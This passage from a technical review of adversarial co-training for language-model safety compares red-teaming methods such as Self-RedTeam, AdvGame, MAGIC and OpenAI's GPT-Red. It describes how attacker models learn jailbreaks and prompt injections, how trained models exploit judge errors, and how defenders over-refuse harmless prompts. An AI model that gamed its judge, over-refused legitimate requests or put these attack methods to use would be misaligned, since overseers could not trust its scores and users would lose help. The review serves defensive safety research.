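n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, n = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. With only 100 attempts in each group, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time. Smaller rates need far more attempts. The same formula gives Kaur's figure of 4,670 per group for distinguishing 0.5% from 1%.

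If the developer already knows that the first rate is 5%, only the second needs measuring. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that this takes about 185 attempts in the case of errors by safety judges. But a defender's rate with its training partners is also an estimate, so 430 is usually the better guide. The 430 figure applies to each column separately, so checking five held-out partners individually takes about 2,150 attempts per training run.

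Real attempts are rarely independent. Ten attacks built from one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten attacks from different scenarios. The usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 430 attempts become about 820. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful actions, had about 252 trials per model in each condition. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 percentage points, an estimate that doesn't account for the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario.

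An attacker that adapts during a conversation raises a similar problem. If it sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the defender's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Counting each message as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence.

If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If none of 520 succeeds, the limit falls to 0.57%. These limits apply only to attackers like those tested.

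More attacks also can't make up for too few partners. Suppose one in five of the models a defender might meet can reliably defeat it. If the developer picks three held-out partners at random, the chance that none of them is such a model is 0.8³, or 51%. It takes 14 partners to bring this below 5%. Developers don't pick partners at random from everything in use, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why thousands of attacks from three models are weak evidence about a fourth.

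### Hidden leaks between training and testing

A held-out partner may resemble a training partner even if it has a different name. Developers often distil models, which means training one model on another's outputs, and a partner distilled from a training partner may write much like it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, report that attacks transfer better between models that represent text in similar ways, and that distillation increases transfer even when the distilled model is trained only on harmless replies.

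These relationships can be hard to discover. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have no documented parent. Researchers can compare two models' weights, but this can miss distillation. The test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from unrelated models, but it grouped distilled models with the unrelated ones because they hadn't inherited their teacher's weights. Comparing weights also requires access to them, which rules out most commercial models.

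In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen attacker on examples from Gemini, so the defender may have been exposed to some of Gemini's tendencies even though no Gemini model attacked it directly. A Llama attacker would therefore be a cleaner held-out partner than a Gemini one.

Attackers from unrelated model families may still produce similar attacks if they learned from the same public collection of harmful requests. Using different collections may not solve this, since Kaur finds that AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular ones, cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of requests.

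The judge is another possible leak. If the same model provides the training rewards and scores the final test, the defender may have learned what that judge scores highly instead of how to be safe. Li and colleagues show that a judge can favour a student even without rewarding it directly, though the bias varied and nearly vanished when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two judges.

Plaut trained some models on scores from GPT-5 mini and tested them with Qwen 3 32B as the judge, then did the reverse with others. The developers of Self-RedTeam, another method that trains attacker and defender together, also checked their results with a second judge. *DACE* (2026), a similar training method, used Qwen3Guard for both the training rewards and the tests that resembled training, and GPT-4o for the tests with unseen attackers. The independent judge makes the results with unseen attackers more credible.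 But the judge and the attackers changed together, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't isolate the transfer gap. A developer should score both sets with the same judge, one that had no role in training.

### Changing the partner and the task separately

A test with new partners often involves new tasks too, and safe behaviour may transfer poorly between tasks even when the partners stay the same. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is partly because a task's details affect how to do it safely in a more complicated way than they affect how to do it without regard to safety.

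The researchers' theorem concerns a simple machine whose state at each step depends on its previous state, the controller's action and outside disturbances. A task specifies how bad different states are. For each task, one controller is best on average, and another, which the researchers call safe, is best when the disturbances are as harmful as possible.

They compare the two using the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that calls for it. If the constant is 2, changing the task by 0.1 changes the best controller by at most 0.2. If it is 200, the controller may change by 20, so knowing the right controller for one task reveals little about the right controller for a similar one. Under certain technical conditions, the theorem states that

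L(safe) ≥ c × L(unsafe), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)].

The norm ‖A‖ measures how strongly the machine's state carries over to the next step, and ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect that next state. ‖R⁻¹‖ is large when some actions carry little penalty, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely these properties align. With the other terms fixed, c grows without limit as ‖A‖ approaches zero. But c can be less than 1, and then the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder to generalize. In the researchers' simulations, the safe constant was still consistently larger, even when the technical conditions failed.

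In the experiments, agents learned to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The table gives the average difference between agent and teacher, which can be compared only within each setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple machine, limited data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Simple machine, limited data | Ignores safety | 1.36 | 33.8 |
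| Simulated drone | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| Simulated drone | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Simulated drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Language model managing customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model managing customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The last setting is the most relevant to defenders. A small Llama model learned from GPT-5.2. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% when GPT-5.2 had safety instructions and by 7% when it had none. This experiment tested imitation in one small language model, without partner models, and a larger error doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Reinforcement learning might produce a different result. Still, the effect is large enough that evaluators shouldn't attribute a fall in safety to new partners if the tasks have changed too.

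*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 25 teams submitted language-model agents for activities such as haggling and organizing a strike. The final round used new scenarios and held-out partners, and several participants reported that their agents did much worse than in development. Because the scenarios and partners changed together, nobody could tell how much of the drop was due to the partners. All the submitted agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2, so the contest didn't test transfer to a new model family.

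Leibo and colleagues isolate the effect of the partner by keeping each game's rules and map the same and replacing only the other players. In some tests a few unfamiliar agents join a group of familiar ones, and in others the trained agent joins a mostly unfamiliar group. A developer could do the same with a defender and the suppliers' agents around it.

A full test would cover all four combinations of familiar or new partners with familiar or new tasks. In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed 10% of the time when both are familiar, 14% when only the partners are new, 25% when only the tasks are new, and 40% when both are new. A developer who tested only the first and last combinations would see a 30-point increase and might look for more training partners. The other two combinations show that new partners alone add 4 points and new tasks alone add 15, while the remaining 11 appear only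 when both change. More training partners might help somewhat, but the defender's handling of new tasks is the bigger problem.

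## Training a defender against an attacker that keeps learning

Developers have usually found attacks that succeed against a finished model, retrained the model to resist them, and started again. The defender is then always behind the attacker, and an attacker that faces an unchanging model can keep using the first trick that works. In co-training, the attacker and defender learn together, so each faces recent versions of the other. *AgentSafeEvo* did this for tasks that involve software tools. Four other methods do it for ordinary chat, where the attacker writes a prompt and the defender answers it. Unlike AdvEvo-MARL, none of these four trains a network of connected agents, but their experiments are detailed enough to show what a learning attacker contributes.

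### How Self-RedTeam works

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, repeats these steps:

1. A program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The researchers used 26,000 seeds, half of each kind.
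2. The model receives instructions to act as the attacker. It reasons privately, then rewrites the seed. A harmful request should stay harmful but become harder to recognize, while a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The same model receives the rewritten prompt with instructions to act as the defender. It can't see the attacker's reasoning. It also reasons privately, then replies.
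4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The program converts these labels into a reward for each role, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights.

Half of the seed requests skip the rewriting step, so the defender also trains on requests in their original form. Because some seeds are harmless, the defender can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

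Let h be the number of points at stake for keeping the reply harmless, and f the number at stake for refusing only when the prompt is harmful. The defender's score is then:

| Prompt | Reply | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful | −h − f |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
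| Harmless | Harmful | −h + f |

The attacker receives the negative of this score, so this part of the game is zero-sum. Two other rewards are not zero-sum. Both roles gain points if their private reasoning and public text follow the required format, and lose points if they don't. The attacker also gains points if the rewritten prompt matches its seed in being harmful or harmless, and loses points if it doesn't.

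Because one set of weights learns from opposite rewards, the algorithm evaluates each role separately. It subtracts a small penalty for departing from the original model, then computes

advantage = (score − average score for that role) / standard deviation for that role.

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the defender's average score is +1 and the attacker's is −1. If the algorithm pooled the two roles, the average would be 0, and an attack that scored −0.5 would get a negative advantage even though it did better than the average attack. Liu and colleagues found that normalizing the two roles separately was particularly important for good results.

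The last component is a supervised loss that preserves the model's conversational ability. The original model answers 30,000 harmless prompts before training, and the model being trained learns to reproduce those answers during self-play. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B won 36.9% of comparisons before training. It won 21.0% after self-play alone and 38.1% after self-play with the supervised loss.

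### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues concerns a simplified version of this game. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe reply scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem states that if their strategies form an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof is by contradiction:

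- Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt p.
- An attacker that always sent p would bring the average score down to −1.
- The equilibrium attacker is a best reply to this defender, so it must do at least as well. The equilibrium score is therefore −1.
- But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against any attacker.
- The defender could therefore do better by changing its strategy, so this was not an equilibrium.

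The same argument applies to the scores in the table if h is larger than f. Refusing then always earns at least h − f, which is positive, and every harmful reply earns less than zero. *MAGIC* uses similar rewards and sets h to 1 and f to 0.5.

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models generate replies partly at random. An appendix to *MAGIC* shows that the theorem then guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender's equilibrium score is 0.3, and the equilibrium attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender would answer that prompt with a safe reply worth 0.5 nine times in ten and an unsafe reply worth −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. Because this is above 0.3, the attacker has no reason to switch to the prompt, even though one reply in ten is unsafe.

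*MAGIC* proves a stronger result by assuming that the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every reply the defender might give then earns the highest available score, which is at least zero because the defender can always refuse. But this assumes much of what a developer would like to establish, because training directly rewards good replies only to the prompts that come up, and transfer depends on how the defender replies to others.

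### Between the theorem and a trained model

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but find it encouraging that their defender's replies were harmless almost 100% of the time by the end of training. But KataGo also beat nearly every attacker it trained against, then lost most of its games to a new one.

"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge, and judges can rate the same trained model very differently. *MAGIC* reports results for 320 plain harmful requests from HarmBench. Qwen3Guard rated the original Qwen2.5-7B's replies harmful for 25.0% of these requests, and GPT-4o did so for 25.6%. After training with Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rates were 1.9% and 13.4%, a reduction of 92% by Qwen3Guard's ratings but only 48% by GPT-4o's. Self-RedTeam's defender trained with WildGuard instead, and its rates were 4.7% under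 Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o, so overfitting to Qwen3Guard doesn't fully explain the gap between judges.

The extra rewards change the game as well. Liu and colleagues interpret them as rules about which strategies are allowed, so the main score stays zero-sum. An equilibrium defender would then be safe against every attacker that follows the rules. Training only penalizes violations, so it approximates this game if the penalties are large enough. The argument doesn't cover the supervised loss, which also updates the weights.

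Finally, the guarantee applies only to messages within the game, where the attacker sends one prompt and the defender gives one reply. It doesn't cover conversations with several turns, instructions hidden in a tool's output, or offers from a supplier's agent.

### What the attacker's learning adds

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B in several ways to find out which components matter. The first three result columns in the table give attack success rates on fixed sets of adversarial prompts. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people have shared online. The next column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

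| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Defender only, supervised loss | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, supervised loss (full method) | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
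| Self-play, no private reasoning or supervised loss | 4.7% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

With the supervised loss, self-play reduced attack success more than defender-only training did on WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, but made no difference on DAN. The private reasoning seems unnecessary for a model of this kind. Without it or the supervised loss, the defender was safer than the full version on all three sets and almost as good at conversation, though it answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. The reasoning mattered much more for Llama-3.1-8B, which answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts without it, compared with 93.6% for the full version.

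The comparison with defender-only training doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's learning. The defender-only runs used the seed prompts as written, while self-play provided 50% more training samples, many of them harder. A better comparison would use an attacker that rewrites prompts in both cases but learns in only one.

Such comparisons exist for two other methods. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models. When the attacker learned only to follow the required format, not to attack better, attacks on the final Qwen2.5-7B defender succeeded 16.6% of the time on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On DAN, the rates were 15.0% and 10.3%.

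In *MAGIC*, letting the attacker keep learning mostly reduced over-refusal, whereas in AdvGame it improved safety. The difference is perhaps because *MAGIC*'s attacker was already skilled when frozen. It first learns 20 ways of rewriting prompts from examples and then continues to learn against the defender. Freezing it after the first stage lowered attack success on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%. But that defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, while the defender with a learning attacker answered 94.5%. Removing the attacker altogether made over-refusal much worse on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, where the defender answered fewer than half.

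An attacker also needs a learning opponent. Liu and colleagues trained one against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 of its attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of them, even though the attacks started from varied seeds. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%. The researchers also calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

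and each p is the share of attacks that use a given tactic. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, this number would be 4. It was 1.9 for the attacker with a fixed opponent and 4.6 in self-play. A defender that improves makes yesterday's best tactic less profitable, which gives the attacker a reason to try others.

### Tests with new attackers

Liu and colleagues tested transfer with three attack methods not used in training. In PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt based on the defender's reply. AutoDAN repeatedly combines and alters readable prompts and keeps the most successful ones. In X-Teaming, GPT-4o plans a conversation and Qwen2.5-32B carries it out over three turns. The table gives attack success before and after training, with WildGuardTest's fixed adversarial prompts for comparison.

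| Defender | WildGuardTest | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% → 24.5% | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% → 17.9% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.9% → 8.0% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

All twelve figures improved, so the defenders learned something that applies beyond their training attacker. But the size of the improvement depends heavily on the attack. For the 7B model, attack success fell by a relative 41% on WildGuardTest but only 9% against X-Teaming. The larger models improved proportionally more on WildGuardTest, while the smallest model improved the most against X-Teaming.

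The X-Teaming results come from only 50 harmful goals. The 7B model's improvement amounts to four goals and the 14B model's to five, so either improvement could be due to chance. The method also tries ten plans for each goal and counts the attack as successful if any plan works, which can hide progress. If each plan independently succeeded 50% of the time, halving that rate would lower the reported success rate only from 99.9% to 94%.

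*MAGIC* repeated the test on the 7B model with 158 goals and used the larger Qwen2.5-72B to carry out the plans. Self-RedTeam lowered the any-of-ten figure from 94.9% to 89.9%, but the success rate of individual plans barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%. By the second measure, self-play gave the 7B model almost no protection against attacks that unfold over a conversation. *MAGIC*'s own defender reduced that rate to 43.0%.

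It is unclear whether the unfamiliar models or the unfamiliar format caused the weaker results with X-Teaming. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, while X-Teaming spreads a request over several turns, so the format changed along with the models. The better results with PAIR, which sends its attacks as single prompts, suggest that the format is at least part of the problem.

Even the PAIR results look weaker in other teams' tests of the released 7B model. Paulus and colleagues found a fall from 45.0% to 37.2%, and *MAGIC* reports a fall from 44.4% to 31.9%. Both teams were promoting competing methods and used their own settings, but both found a modest benefit.

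### One set of weights or two

Liu and colleagues share weights between the attacker and defender mainly to save memory. They also argue that a model that attacks itself can find its own weaknesses instead of overfitting to an outside attacker's usual methods.

Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions can't be a safe defender. Anyone who obtains the trained model might be able to use it to write attacks, and Liu and colleagues themselves recommend restricted access and additional safeguards. Another objection is that the attacker may start refusing to write attacks as the defender learns to refuse. Liu and colleagues found such refusals in 25.3% of the attacks they sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, but in no more than 0.11% of those from any Qwen model.

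AdvGame uses separate weights and also changes the rewards. When the seed is harmful, the defender should deflect the request by offering safe, related information, and the attacker tries to make it comply. When the seed is harmless, the defender should comply, and the attacker tries to make it deflect. Gibberish achieves neither model's aim, whereas in a zero-sum game the attacker could succeed just by making the defender produce it. Because AdvGame is not zero-sum, the guarantee for players from different zero-sum equilibria no longer applies.

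The judge in AdvGame compares two replies instead of scoring each one. If w is the better reply and l the worse one, the defender's loss is

−log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]),

where π is the current model's probability of writing a reply, π₀ is the original model's, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The attacker has a similar loss for pairs of attacks.

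Paulus and colleagues also tested AdvGame-GRPO, a version that uses a more standard reinforcement learning algorithm and scores each reply individually. It is the closest available comparison with Self-RedTeam. The table shows attack success against defenders that started as Qwen2.5-7B. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several revisions at each step, and GCG uses the defender's internal calculations to find attack strings, which are often unreadable.

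| Defender | WildJailbreak | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 22.3% | 15.0% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 23.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame-GRPO did better than Self-RedTeam on everything except GCG, but the separate weights may not be the reason. It also used different rewards and a judge with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. The two versions of AdvGame both use separate weights, yet their results differ greatly. An experiment that changed only whether the attacker and defender share weights would isolate the effect, but none of the four methods was published with one.

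*MAGIC* keeps the main score zero-sum and updates its two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does the same with its AdvGRPO method. Using separate models allows the attacker to be larger than the defender. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time against a 7B defender trained with a 14B attacker, compared with 31.7% against one trained with a 7B attacker. The defender trained with the larger attacker also answered fewer of the harmless prompts, 88.8% instead of 95.6%.

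The attacker's initial skill may matter too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started co-training with an untrained attacker, average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the defender soon wins almost every round and has little to learn from. But the standard deviation across three runs with the untrained attacker was 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

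### Which opponents were new

A claim that co-training "generalizes to unseen models" may be about the attacker or the defender. The table separates the two.

| Method | New attacks on the defender | New targets for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | PAIR, AutoDAN, and X-Teaming with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B | None |
| AdvGame | PAIR, TAP and GCG | Self-RedTeam's defender |
| MAGIC | GCG and AutoDAN; PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo with Qwen2.5-7B; X-Teaming with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B | Llama, Mistral and Gemini models |
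| AdvGRPO | Fixed prompts only | Phi, Llama and Gemma models |

AdvGRPO's attacker transferred well to new model families. Its strongest version trained against GPT-4.1 and then succeeded in 82% to 93% of attempts against Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These results don't measure the defender, which faced only fixed prompts. *MAGIC*'s attacker also transferred, raising success against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.7% to 31.3% and against Mistral-7B from 46.8% to 64.2%. Both attackers could be useful held-out partners for testing other defenders.

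AdvGame provides the only test of a trained attacker against a defender from another method. Its attacker succeeded 40.9% of the time against Self-RedTeam's defender, compared with 55.6% against the original model. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, so the defender was new to the attacker but came from the same model family. Paulus and colleagues didn't test Self-RedTeam's attacker against AdvGame's defender.

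AdvGame's training reduced its own attacker's success by 44.3 points, PAIR's by 37.8, TAP's by 38.8 and GCG's by 36.3. So 85%, 88% and 82% of the safety gain carried over to PAIR, TAP and GCG, which is strong evidence of transfer to new attack methods. These shares are approximate because the methods make different numbers of attempts. In *MAGIC*, the untrained Qwen attacker's success fell by 26.8 points and the trained attacker's by 49, so 55% of the gain carried over, when the most that could have carried over was 76%.

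*MAGIC* used Qwen2.5-7B to write the attacks for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. Its main defender had started from the same model, so testing it against these new attack methods didn't test it against a new model family. The Llama-3.1-8B defender is a better test, if its training attacker was also a Llama model. Training reduced PAIR's success rate against it from 37.2% to 20.9%, TAP's from 45.9% to 24.7%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 59.7% to 26.6%. These are substantial improvements, but they involve only one new family, represented by a small model that had not been trained to attack.

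An "uncensored" model, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse, may be a poor choice for developers looking for a new attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these models are often weak attackers. An uncensored Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in no more than 14.1% of attempts against GPT-4.1, while the best of their trained attackers reached about 90%.

### Costs and warning signs

Self-RedTeam takes little compute. Training the 7B model with the supervised loss took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. Defender-only training with the same loss took about 13% less time. AdvGame was allowed up to 48 hours on 16 H200s, or 768 GPU-hours, about 64 times as much. The extra compute may explain some of AdvGame's advantage, though AdvGame also produces a separate attacker that developers can reuse to test other models.

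Developers should measure the variety of attacks throughout training, because a defender trained against a narrow attacker risks the kind of overfitting described in *GPT-Red*. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though its opponent was learning. They suggest that this is why attacks from DAN still succeeded 24.0% of the time. Two techniques that encourage varied wording didn't solve the problem, because an attacker can phrase the same tactic in many ways. Counting tactics is therefore better than measuring differences in wording.

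Unfaithful rewrites, which change what the prompt asks for, are another warning sign, because an attacker can score well with them while the defender learns the wrong lesson. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the measure of faithfulness fell to about 60%, even though the attacker lost points for unfaithful rewrites. AdvGame is stricter and never ranks an unfaithful rewrite above a faithful one. *MAGIC* has no reward for faithfulness, and it uses the seed prompt, not the rewritten one, to judge whether a refusal was appropriate. Its attacker could therefore turn a harmless seed into a harmful request, and the defender would lose points for refusing it.

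A rising reward can also be misleading. When AdvGame's judge scored replies individually instead of comparing them, both models appeared to improve during training, but attack success against the finished defender rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. The models had probably learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Checking intermediate versions with a second judge would help reveal this before training ends.

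Developers should also watch for over-refusal. Attacks on the Llama version of AdvGame-GRPO succeeded only 1.5% of the time on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, but the model answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 98.8% for the original model. The main version of AdvGame answered 69.9% with Llama and 94.4% with Qwen. Paulus and colleagues think the Llama attacker was too weak to write harmless prompts that looked convincingly like attacks, so the defender got too little practice recognizing them. They suggest adding a varied set of such prompts to the training data.

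## Widening the pool of training opponents

The four co-training methods for chat each train the defender against a single attacker. If that attacker ends up using only a few tactics, the defender gets little experience of any others, so developers have tried adding more opponents.

The idea goes back to image classifiers, which developers made more robust by training them on altered images. They produced these images with a quick calculation based on the classifier's own weights. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that a classifier could learn to make this calculation produce weak alterations instead of learning to recognize altered images. It then resisted attacks calculated from its own weights but failed on images altered to fool another network. The researchers added training images altered to fool several other networks with fixed weights.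 The classifier couldn't weaken those attacks, and it became more resistant to attacks from networks outside the training pool, although later attack methods undid some of the gain.

### GPT-Red's many defenders

OpenAI applied a similar idea to language models in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, an attacker specializing in prompt injection, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. They describe this as the largest safety training run documented at the time.

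GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each round, a program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as stealing private data) and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red can try out drafts on the defender before it submits a final attack. The program discards the drafts and checks that the final attack changes only the permitted text. An attack that changes anything else earns no reward. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. Both models learn from the result, with GPT-Red rewarded if the attack achieves its goal and the defender rewarded if it resists and finishes its original task.

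In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that using many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to look for each defender's particular weakness.

For example, suppose three defenders each have a different weakness. The right tactic succeeds 80% of the time against a defender, and any other tactic succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker that always uses the same tactic succeeds in (80% + 10% + 10%) / 3, or about 33%, of its attempts, while an attacker that works out which defender it faces can succeed in 80%. With only one defender, one tactic is enough to succeed 80% of the time, so the attacker gains nothing by learning the other two. The attacker needs the practice attempts to tell the defenders apart, because otherwise it would gain nothing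 from knowing all three tactics.

To test whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Successful attacks often failed on other defenders, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to each one. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating its training defender but did worse against held-out ones, and it was more likely to repeat itself. The team gives no figures for that last comparison.

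These experiments show that a wider pool produces a more versatile attacker. The evidence on whether it also produces a safer defender is less direct. In a smaller experiment, a defender trained against a learning attacker improved faster, and ended up more robust on held-out direct prompt injections, than defenders trained against fixed attackers. But that experiment varied whether the attacker learned, not the number of opponents, and Wallace and colleagues don't compare defenders trained with small and large pools.

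### How well GPT-5.6 resisted held-out attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training its production model GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had done the same for each production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red had been trained against many defenders, but its attacks exposed GPT-5.6 to only one attacker.

The tests held out different things, and the results vary accordingly.

| Attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
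|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks that OpenAI kept out of training | Stronger attacks, new datasets, or the whole domain of agentic coding | It resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| GPT-Red, adapting its attacks to GPT-5.6 | Scenarios from a public competition held in 2025 | Attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | Human attackers and their scenarios | It resisted all of them, after the team corrected one grading error |
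| Text that imitates the model's own private reasoning | Probably little, since a related attacker wrote it | It resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row looks much worse than the second partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. For one test in that row, OpenAI measured how often each attack succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. A model that resists half of an especially strong set of attacks may resist nearly all ordinary ones. Labeling errors also make a perfect score impossible on some tests.

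The human attacks are the only ones in the table that didn't come from an OpenAI model. But people wrote them before GPT-5.6 existed, so they couldn't adapt them to it, and fixed attacks are easier to resist than adaptive ones. The last row compares models several versions apart, so other improvements to GPT-5.6 may account for some of the change. Wallace and colleagues also set out to measure over-refusal, but they don't publish a figure for it.

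OpenAI names no defenders from other developers in GPT-Red's pool. It describes the pool as past models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red itself began as GPT-5.5. The adaptive attacker in the held-out exercise was GPT-Red again. GPT-5.6's results therefore show that its training transfers to new tasks and to new attacks by a familiar attacker, but they are not evidence of transfer to an adaptive attacker from another model family. The manufacturer whose suppliers run Llama or Gemini agents would have some reason for optimism, but no direct measurement. OpenAI could get one by training an attacker from another developer's open model the way it trained GPT-Red and using that attacker only for testing.

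### Opponents that change during training

Few developers can afford a run the size of GPT-Red's. A cheaper way to widen the pool is to keep replacing the attacker, as Yun, St-Charles and colleagues did in *Active Attacks* (2025). Their attacker, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote prompts, and a classifier checked whether the defender's replies were harmful.

At regular intervals, the researchers taught the defender to refuse all the successful prompts found so far. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and cleared its memory of earlier attacks. Old attacks no longer earned a reward, so each new attacker had to find new ones. The researchers trained the final defender on the prompts from every round together, so that the most recent round wouldn't have too much influence.

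*Active Attacks* compares its method with three other ways to train an attacker. REINFORCE makes successful prompts more likely. PPO with novelty adds a reward for prompts unlike earlier ones. A GFlowNet is trained to produce many kinds of successful prompt in proportion to their reward, instead of only the best kind. *Active Attacks* builds on the GFlowNet. The table shows the average success rate of attacks from the various methods against four small defenders after training.

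| Training attacks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 63.4% | 56.8% | 67.1% | 60.4% |
| REINFORCE | 12.3% | 14.3% | 28.2% | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| PPO with novelty | 11.5% | 19.1% | 20.5% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
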